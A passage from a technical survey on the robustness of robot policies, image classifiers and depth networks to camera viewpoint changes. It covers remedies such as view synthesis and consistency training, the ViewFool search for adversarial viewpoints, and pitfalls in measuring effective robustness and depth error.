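Another approach keeps the policy unchanged and changes its input. Heo and colleagues use a network that takes the current images and the parameters of the training and current cameras, and synthesises the images the training cameras would have recorded. With the scene camera shifted by up to 15 cm and rotated by up to 60 degrees, this method raised π0.5's average success rate on LIBERO from 69.9% to 94.5%. Training the policy on extra viewpoints instead gave 87.2%.

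The policy's performance depends heavily on the quality of the synthetic picture. On the longest tasks, the policy scored 49.0% with no correction and 31.7% with a simple warp that treats the scene as flat, which misplaces everything that rises above the table. It scored 81.1% when the pixels were projected with exact depth and 88.6% with the synthesis network. Before Heo and colleagues adapted that network to simulated pictures, the policy scored only 33.2% with it, lower than with no correction.

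Pan and colleagues use a depth camera to turn each pixel into a point in space. Their system projects these points into the old camera's view and repairs the resulting picture with a small network. With perfect depth from the simulator, this raised π0.5's score on the camera tests of LIBERO-Plus from 72.0% to 89.1%. A real camera leaves holes in the picture where the old viewpoint would have shown surfaces hidden from the new one. The processing raises the delay before each set of movements from 244 to 478 milliseconds, which Pan and colleagues offset by letting the robot keep moving while it computes.

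### Training for the same action from every view

If the policy may be retrained, the obvious remedy is to train it on more viewpoints. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 varied recordings, and it scored 92.8% on moved cameras, compared with 55.6% for the version trained on the original recordings. But the new training views differed from the test views by only 5 degrees. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the retrained model on a different set of viewpoints, it scored 65.2% overall and 42.1% on the largest shifts.

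Huang and colleagues add a requirement that two views of the same moment lead to the same movement. For π0.5, let u be the correct adjustment to the random starting numbers, and v₀ and v₁ the network's predictions from the old and new view. With m as the average of the two predictions and d as half their difference, the ordinary loss is

½ (|v₀ − u|² + |v₁ − u|²) = |m − u|² + |d|²

Also penalising |v₀ − v₁|² only increases the weight on d, by a factor of about 2.8 in their settings. This trains the network more strongly to make its own outputs consistent, but adds no new target.

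Training on paired views without this penalty raised success on moved cameras from 16.8% to 79.8%, and adding the penalty raised it further to 87.2%, so most of the gain came from the varied views. Success fell to 25.8% when Huang and colleagues applied the penalty to views of different moments, so both views in a pair have to show the same moment.

They also withheld parts of the camera range from training. The penalty still helped with larger distances, larger turns and positions further around the table, but it made results worse when the camera was raised by 15 degrees and training had included only 8. This may be partly because raising a camera changes the relation between height in the image and distance, as in the driving tests.

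### Moving in the camera's own frame

In CamVLA, by Li, Jiang and colleagues, the network outputs the movement relative to the camera and a separate estimate of the camera's pose. Multiplying the movement by the estimated rotation R gives the command for the arm. The camera's position cancels out because a movement is the difference between two points, and both contain the same offset. Errors in the estimated pose therefore affect the robot only if they are errors in rotation.

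In simulation, π0 was trained from viewpoints 15 degrees apart and tested on viewpoints in between. CamVLA raised success from 33.2% to 51.4%, and supplying the true camera pose raised it only slightly more, to 52.3%. With training viewpoints 45 degrees apart, success was 16.8% without CamVLA, 21.2% with it, and 26.3% with the true camera pose. CamVLA therefore reduces the need for varied training views but doesn't remove it.

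### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Before use | While the robot runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the features | One demonstration per task from the new view | Nothing extra |
| Synthesising the old view | Sometimes extra pictures to adapt the synthesis network | Calibrated cameras, a graphics processor and about 37 ms for two views |
| Re-rendering from depth | Existing demonstration videos | A depth camera, its pose relative to the old one and about 230 ms |
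| Same action across views | Retraining on simultaneous views of each moment | Nothing extra |
| Camera-frame movements | Retraining on demonstrations from several calibrated cameras | Nothing extra |

The first remedy suits a camera that is remounted once, but a handheld camera would need a new demonstration at every moment. Heo and colleagues did run their system with handheld cameras, but they tracked the cameras using printed markers on the table. The two retraining methods avoid calibration during use, but they need data that most existing robot recordings lack, because those recordings show each moment from a single scene camera.

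The LIBERO-Plus scores can't be used to rank these methods. Re-rendering reached 89.1% and consistent actions reached 87.2%, but the first policy had an intact wrist view and started from 72.0%, while the second had no such view. Pan and colleagues list a higher score, 96.3%, for Anchor-Align, which adapts the policy itself.

### Results on real robots

Three of the groups report success counts, or percentages that convert to them, for real robots with a moved camera.

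| Test | Trials per method | Successes without remedy | Successes with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action across views: closing a laptop | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| Same action across views: battery into box | 30 | 17 | 23 |
| Same action across views: headphones off stand | 30 | 5 | 14 |
| Re-rendering, π0.5, camera moved 0.4 m | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Re-rendering, π0.5, camera moved 1.6 m | 30 | 4 | 25 |
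| Re-rendering, GR00T, camera moved 1.6 m | 30 | 2 | 24 |
| Camera-frame movements, π0, camera turned 15° | 300 | 48 | 88 |
| Camera-frame movements, GR00T, camera turned 15° | 300 | 44 | 99 |

In the first three rows, the policy without the remedy had also trained on three camera positions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the consistency penalty. From those three positions, the two versions did about equally well, with 80 and 79 successes in 90. The headphones task remained difficult because the gripper has to line up with a thin band that the new views partly hide, and no training objective can recover what the picture doesn't show. From the highest camera position, successes on this task rose from 0 to 4 in 10.

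The gains from re-rendering are the largest, but each count is out of 30 trials, six on each of five tasks. CamVLA was tested in many more trials. With the cameras in their training positions, it raised π0's success from 63.3% to 79.0%. When the cameras were turned by 15 degrees, success fell by 47 percentage points for ordinary π0 and by 50 for CamVLA. Much of CamVLA's advantage on the real robot therefore comes from learning better from several cameras, rather than from losing less when they move.

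Heo and colleagues ran each of four tasks ten times and found success rates close to those from the training view. They replaced only one of the policy's two views, so the other was unchanged from training. Li, Zhang and colleagues report consistent success on five real tasks after a single demonstration but give no trial counts.

### Policies that predict video

Some newer policies start from a video model and predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. According to Pan and colleagues, published tests show that these policies withstand changes in lighting and noise but remain sensitive to camera shifts. In the LIBERO-Plus camera test results they compiled, two such policies scored 28.7% and 54.8%, and a third that had trained on paired views scored 76.0%.

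WorldVLA, which also learns to predict the next image but did not start from a video model, scored lowest with a moved camera among the ten models Fei and colleagues tested. A network can predict the next frame from a fixed camera without encoding the camera's position, so this kind of training can leave its mapping from pixels to movements unchanged.

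## How robustness to viewpoint and geometry is measured

Some failures are obvious, such as a robot's success rate falling from 91% to 13% because its camera moved. Most comparisons show smaller differences, and in these the size of the reported failure depends on how the experimenters chose the new views and what they compared the results with. For depth networks, it also depends on how they fitted the predictions to the true depths before scoring them.

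### What each kind of test can show

Photographs taken specially for a test, such as those in ObjectNet, show how a network performs on real images from views that photographers usually avoid. They are weaker evidence of why a network fails, because a chair photographed on its side usually also differs in lighting and surroundings from the chairs in the ordinary test set. Rendered images avoid this problem because the experimenter can change one thing at a time, but they are artificial, and the experimenter still decides what to vary and by how much.

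Both designs usually give an average over views that somebody selected. An automated search instead looks for the views, within set limits, on which the network does worst. Suppose a classifier mislabels every mug from 2% of directions. Its accuracy on random views will be 98%, but a successful search will find a failure for every mug. The average matters for a camera that views mugs from random directions, while the worst case matters when a drone could hover in the wrong place or somebody wants the classifier to fail.

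### How ViewFool searches for bad viewpoints

Alcorn and colleagues needed a 3D model of each object for their pose search. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the 3D model with 100 pictures of the object from known viewpoints. It used these to train a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that outputs a colour and a density for a given position in space and viewing direction. Combining these outputs along each pixel's line of sight produces a picture from a new viewpoint.

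Six numbers v describe the viewpoint, three for rotation and three for position. Dong and colleagues limited each number to a range in which people should still recognise the object. They then looked for the probability distribution p over viewpoints that maximises

E[L(f(R(v)), c)] + λ · H(p),  with H(p) = −E[log p(v)]

Here R(v) is the rendered picture, f is the classifier and c is the correct label. The loss L is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low score, and E is the average over viewpoints drawn from p. H is the entropy of p, which is larger when p is more spread out, and λ sets the weight given to the entropy.

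Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its weight on the single worst viewpoint, because an average can't exceed the maximum. A single viewpoint has little practical use, since nobody can place a real camera exactly there. A failure at one viewpoint might also come from a flaw in the NeRF's picture, which is unlikely to mislead the classifier across a whole region of viewpoints. Spreading the distribution also helps the search leave regions that are only moderately bad.

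Dong and colleagues drew 50 viewpoints at a time, measured the classifier's loss on each and shifted the sampling distribution towards those with the highest losses. They repeated this 100 times. They did not calculate gradients through the renderer because that would have taken more than 300 GB of memory for one 400 × 400 picture.

They tested the method on 100 synthetic objects, so they could compare the NeRF's pictures with pictures of the original 3D models. The table gives the share of pictures that two classifiers mislabelled.

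| Pictures mislabelled | ResNet-50, no entropy term | ResNet-50, with entropy term | ViT-B/16, no entropy term | ViT-B/16, with entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoints drawn from p, NeRF | 92.0% | 88.8% | 85.0% | 82.1% |
| Central viewpoint, NeRF | 96% | 98% | 91% | 92% |
| Central viewpoint, original model | 87% | 91% | 77% | 88% |

The entropy term slightly lowered the failure rate across the whole distribution, because a wider region includes some harmless viewpoints. But it made the failures carry over better from the NeRF to the original model, most clearly for ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 mislabelled 19% of the pictures that Dong and colleagues had used to build the NeRFs, and 54% of pictures from random viewpoints within the permitted ranges. Much of the failure therefore comes from the choice of ranges rather than from the search.

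Dong and colleagues also photographed eight real objects with a phone, ran the search on them and filmed each object from close to the viewpoint the search found. ResNet-50 mislabelled 81% to 100% of the frames for seven of the objects, including a pineapple and a school bus. It mislabelled no frames of the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

ImageNet-V is a fixed test set of 10,000 pictures made from the viewpoints found for the synthetic objects. Most of the 40 classifiers tested labelled 70% to 80% of ordinary views correctly, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. Transformers did best, possibly because the viewpoints came from a search against ResNet-50, a convolutional network. However, the choice of target seems to have made little difference to two transformers, DeiT-B and Swin-B. Their failure rates were 69% and 60% on viewpoints found against ResNet-50, and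 69% and 59% on those found against another transformer, ViT-B/16.

### Training against the worst views

In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) ran a similar search during training. An object often has several regions of viewpoints that fool the model, so they replaced ViewFool's single Gaussian with a mixture of 15. These regions were similar for objects in the same category, so a training view of one sofa could also come from the distribution found for another.

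The experiments used 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet categories, with 90% for training and 10% for testing. In each condition with added views, the network trained on both rendered views and ordinary photographs.

| Accuracy | ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | ResNet-50, worst views | ViT-B/16, ordinary photographs | ViT-B/16, worst views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added views | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
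| Usual views added | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Random views added | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Worst views added | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

The networks also improved on objects they hadn't trained on. When Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on failed poses, most of the gain did not extend to new objects. One likely reason for the difference is that each category now had nine training objects instead of one.

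The gains were much smaller on real photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet and from 64.7% to 66.0% on Common Objects in 3D. The NeRFs were built only from pictures taken from above the object, so the training included no reliable views of undersides, whereas ObjectNet includes overturned objects and also varies the background. A large improvement on views that a search can reach is therefore weak evidence of a large improvement elsewhere.

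*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds a method that gives a certified radius, a distance from a viewpoint within which the model's answer is guaranteed not to change. The paper adds this guarantee because a search can find no failures even when some exist.

### Changing one thing at a time

*Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Procedural Depth Evaluation (PDE), a benchmark that tests depth estimation on rendered scenes. The scenes come from Infinigen, a program that builds objects and surroundings from randomised code. Each of the 38 scenes has a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus as its main object. Nugent and colleagues changed one aspect of a scene at a time, in 12 ways with up to 60 settings each, which gave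 13,693 variations. They tested nine depth networks, none of which had trained on Infinigen scenes.

For one original picture and N altered versions, let xᵢ be the predicted depth map and yᵢ the true one, with i = 0 for the original. Let Δ be an error measure such as AbsRel. The three scores are

average error: μ = 1/(N + 1) · Σ Δ(xᵢ, yᵢ), summed from i = 0 to N

accuracy instability: σ = 1/N · Σ (Δ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − μ)², summed from i = 0 to N

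self-inconsistency: κ = 1/N · Σ Δ(xᵢ, x₀)², summed from i = 1 to N

Suppose one network has errors of 4%, 4% and 4% on an original picture and two altered versions, and another has errors of 2%, 4% and 6%. Both have an average error of 4%, but the first has an instability of 0 and the second has an instability of (4 + 0 + 4) / 2 = 4, so a developer can rely less on the second network's average.

Self-inconsistency measures how much a network's predictions differ from each other, without using the true depth. If a surface is 10 m away and a network predicts 9.6 m under one lamp and 10.4 m under another, both errors are 4% and the instability is 0, but the predictions differ by about 8%. The measure makes sense only when the change leaves the object's correct depth map the same, or rotates or rescales it in a known way. Nugent and colleagues calculated it for five networks. They excluded networks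 that predict depth or disparity up to an unknown shift, because they couldn't choose the shift for the original prediction without using the true depth.

The table gives the main object's scores as percentages. The first two columns are averages over nine networks, and the last is an average over five. The published values are probably square roots or unsquared averages, even though the formulas contain squares, because the values for different error measures are in proportion only if they are ordinary percentages.

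| Change | Average error | Instability | Self-inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal length, with the camera moved to keep the object's size in the picture | 1.94 | 0.55 | – |
| Camera roll | 2.06 | 0.42 | 2.42 |
| Deforming the object | 1.68 | 0.40 | – |
| New materials throughout the scene | 1.71 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
| Pitching the camera or turning it sideways | 1.72 | 0.35 | – |
| Hiding 10% to 40% of the object behind bars | 1.97 | 0.35 | – |
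| New material for the object | 1.77 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| Rotating the object | 1.74 | 0.31 | – |
| Moving the object | 1.75 | 0.26 | – |
| Resizing the object | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.12 |
| Lighting | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.44 |

Camera roll and focal-length changes were harder than object rotation for all nine networks, in both average error and instability. The twelfth change put the object in an unsuitable place, such as a chair under water. In a small set of hand-made scenes, this raised errors less than giving the object a bizarre shape did.

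The ranking of difficulty depends partly on the size of the changes. Nugent and colleagues kept object rotations small because rotating an object alters the correct depth map, and there is no clear way to match an angle of roll to an angle of object rotation. Plotting error against angle for each kind of change would make the results easier to interpret. The result for lighting is stronger, since the networks stayed stable even under lighting changes that produced strong shadows.

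Depth Pro had the lowest average error (1.24), but UniDepthV2 was the most stable (instability of 0.27 against 0.30). When the camera rolled, their average errors were almost the same, but Depth Pro's instability was 0.50 and UniDepthV2's was 0.32. In one scene, Depth Pro did better than UniDepthV2 at small angles but worse at large ones, where it placed the middle of a fish nearer than its head.

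Stability can also come from a strong prior. When Nugent and colleagues added a bump to a desk, Depth Pro predicted a bump of roughly the right shape, while UniDepthV2 predicted a nearly flat surface. Stability scores are therefore useful only alongside accuracy, as with the VLMs whose distance estimates stayed the same but wrong as the camera moved.

### Accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts

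Better classifiers usually do better on unusual pictures too. A new training method may therefore seem to make a network more robust when it has only made it more accurate in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed effective robustness to separate the two:

ρ = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

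The baseline β(x) is the accuracy under shift that one would expect from a network with ordinary accuracy x. They estimated it from 78 standard ImageNet classifiers by fitting a straight line to the logits of the accuracies, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). If the line has slope w and intercept b,

β(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · logit(x) + b))

Suppose w is 1 and b is −1.39, so the shift divides the odds of a correct answer by four. A network that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 1 to 1, or 50% accuracy.

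| | Ordinary accuracy | Expected under shift | Measured under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 50.0% | 56% | +6.0 points |
| Network B | 90% | 69.2% | 72% | +2.8 points |

Network A loses 24 points of accuracy on the shifted pictures and Network B loses 18, but A does better relative to what its ordinary accuracy predicts. B is still the better choice for these pictures because it is right more often.

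Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers. Among the standard networks, ordinary accuracy explained 95% of the variation in accuracy on ObjectNet, and most methods designed to improve robustness gave little benefit beyond what ordinary accuracy predicted. The main exceptions were networks trained on much larger or more varied datasets, which exceeded that prediction by only about one or two points. Robustness to artificial changes such as noise predicted robustness to new photographs weakly at best. Similarly, Dong and colleagues found that networks trained to resist noise and other image alterations did poorly on ImageNet-V.

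In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found straight lines for many other shifts. More training data of the same kind, longer training or a different architecture usually moved a model along the line rather than off it. Their tests included estimating the pose of rendered objects under new lighting and textures, where the line explained 97.5% of the variation. None of the tests isolated viewpoint. The closest used animal photographs from automatic cameras in new places, which differed in angle, lighting and background. There the line explained 88% of the variation for models first trained on ImageNet and 54% for those trained from scratch.

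The pattern is looser for depth networks. Among the 37 models that Chen and colleagues scored on both public datasets and their own recordings, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.82. But the three most accurate models on the public datasets were all versions of MoGe, a specialised depth network, while the top three on the new recordings were all multi-view reconstruction networks. Accuracy on public datasets is therefore a fair guide to which models are broadly good, but it doesn't reliably identify the best one for unusual views.

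### When effective robustness misleads

The measure requires a linear relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift, which some shifts don't have. Miller and colleagues tested tumour classifiers on tissue images from a new hospital and found that models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from 50% to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse under shift.

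When a test set is built from one network's failures, accuracy on it does not rise linearly with ordinary accuracy. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabelled. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among the better ones. A single straight line fitted to all the classifiers would fit both groups poorly.

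The choice of ordinary test set can also change which models appear more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned internet photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models did when the ordinary test was drawn from YFCC. In both cases, the models that hadn't trained on the kind of images in the ordinary test scored lower on it, which lowered their expected accuracy under shift and so raised their apparent robustness.

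Their remedy is to predict accuracy under shift from both ordinary accuracies, x and y:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

In a similar comparison using small images, ImageNet models appeared to have an advantage of 3.9 points when one ordinary test set was the baseline, and 0.6 when two were. The choice of baseline matters most when the models were trained on many different datasets. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) reports no clear linear trend across such models. But training data can also make a real difference to robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes the robustness of CLIP models to which images they were trained on, because changing only the number of images leaves effective robustness unchanged.

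A method can also raise effective robustness while lowering the network's accuracy on the harder test images. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to pixels on the hardest of several neighbouring video frames. On one video dataset, the classifiers' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but their accuracy on those frames was 8.5 points lower than that of the same networks without this training. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the change in accuracy on the harder images, which they call relative robustness. The ResNet-50 that Ruan and colleagues trained on worst-case views made small gains on both measures on ObjectNet, where its accuracy rose 1.5 points with almost no change in ordinary accuracy.

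### How the fitting method changes a depth score

Evaluators usually align a depth prediction with the truth before comparing the two, so the score also depends on the alignment method. Chen and colleagues applied several fitting methods to the same predictions. Their own robust method limits the influence of a few badly wrong pixels by counting small errors by their squares and errors above 5% of the median depth only in proportion to their size. VGGT-Ω had an AbsRel of 6.56% with this method and 10.40% with ordinary least squares. This difference of 3.8 points is much larger than the 0.8 points that separate VGGT-Ω from MoGe-3 in the benchmark's overall average.

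Fitting in the wrong units can distort scores more. Lotus-D outputs disparity, and its error nearly tripled when Chen and colleagues fitted the scale and shift to depth instead of inverse depth. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same fit. The robust fit also favours a network that is right about most of the picture but badly wrong about one distant wall. Such a network may be a poor choice for a drone flying towards that wall.

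Alignment can also hide the very errors that a new viewpoint causes. Fitting a scale completely removes the error from a wrong camera height or focal length in the ground-plane rule. The effect of camera pitch can disappear too. In inverse depth, the ground-plane rule is

1/Z = y / (f · Y)

If the camera pitches down and the network doesn't correct for it, every ground point appears c pixels closer to the usual horizon, so the estimate becomes

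1/Z′ = (y − c) / (f · Y) = 1/Z − c / (f · Y)

The last term is the same for every point on the ground, so a fitted shift in inverse depth removes it. For KITTI's camera and a pitch of 1 degree, the term is 0.0106 per metre. Alignment corrects the earlier estimates, which placed cars at 10, 20 and 40 m too far away, at 11.2, 25.4 and 69.3 m. Errors from roll differ between the left and right of the image, so no single scale and shift can remove them.

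Fitting the scale and shift to a small region hides even more errors. Suppose a chair extends from 3.0 to 3.8 m and a network predicts 5.0 to 5.4 m, so the predicted chair is too far away and half as deep as it should be. Multiplying the prediction by 2 and subtracting 7 m corrects both errors. Nugent and colleagues fitted the scale and shift to the main object's pixels alone, so their scores measure errors in the object's shape but not in its distance or overall depth. This helps explain why the errors are only about 2%. For the same reason, the result for focal length leaves out errors in overall distance, the main effect of an unknown focal length.

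Fitting only a scale roughly doubled the errors, and UniDepthV2 moved narrowly ahead of Depth Pro on rolled images (3.34% error against 3.48%). Roll and focal length were still harder than object rotation on average for the five networks that could be scored this way, so the main finding doesn't depend on the choice of fit.

Alignment can also hide errors in video depth and camera tracking. Aligning each video frame separately hides frame-to-frame changes in the scale of the depth estimates, so Chen and colleagues fitted one scale and shift to the whole clip. For camera paths, the standard method finds the rotation, scale and position that bring the estimated path closest to the true one. A few very wrong positions can skew this fit towards them, and in controlled tests the method understated the error of failed tracks by a factor of up to 2.6.

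### Rendered scenes, leaked scenes and rare views

Rendering is a smaller problem when an experiment compares two rendered pictures of the same scene, because a flaw that affects both equally largely cancels out. It is a larger problem when a network also trains on renderings, as in the experiment by Ruan and colleagues. A large set of pictures can also cover few scenes or objects. PDE's 13,693 variations come from 38 scenes, and ImageNet-V's 10,000 pictures show only 100 objects. Sixty pictures of one chair are far from sixty independent tests, so uncertainty about how the results would carry over to new objects depends mainly on the number of scenes or objects.

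Some test scenes have also appeared in training data. Chen and colleagues left two datasets, ScanNet++ and Spring, out of their ranking for this reason, but they couldn't check the commercial VLMs because their developers don't disclose their training data. Training on test images distorts effective robustness. If Network A in the example had trained on the ordinary test and scored 90% on it instead of 80%, its expected accuracy under shift would rise to 69.2% and its effective robustness would fall from +6.0 to −13.2 points, even though its actual accuracy on unusual views would be the same. Benchmarks like PDE have an advantage because their makers can generate new scenes once the old ones have entered training sets.

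The average error on even a clean test set can obscure a severe weakness if difficult views are rare. If 2% of the pictures had more than 60 degrees of roll and the rest had less than 15, MoGe-3's errors of 23.5% on the first group and 9.8% on the second would average 10.1%. Eliminating the whole effect of roll would then lower the average error by only 0.3 percentage points. Reporting the error separately for each range of roll avoids this problem if each range contains enough scenes.

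A shortcut such as the height cue can inflate combined accuracy in the same way. A VLM that correctly answered 95% of EmbSpatial-Bench's consistent depth questions and 20% of its much rarer counter examples would score 86% on the two groups combined, but 57.5% if both groups had equal weight.
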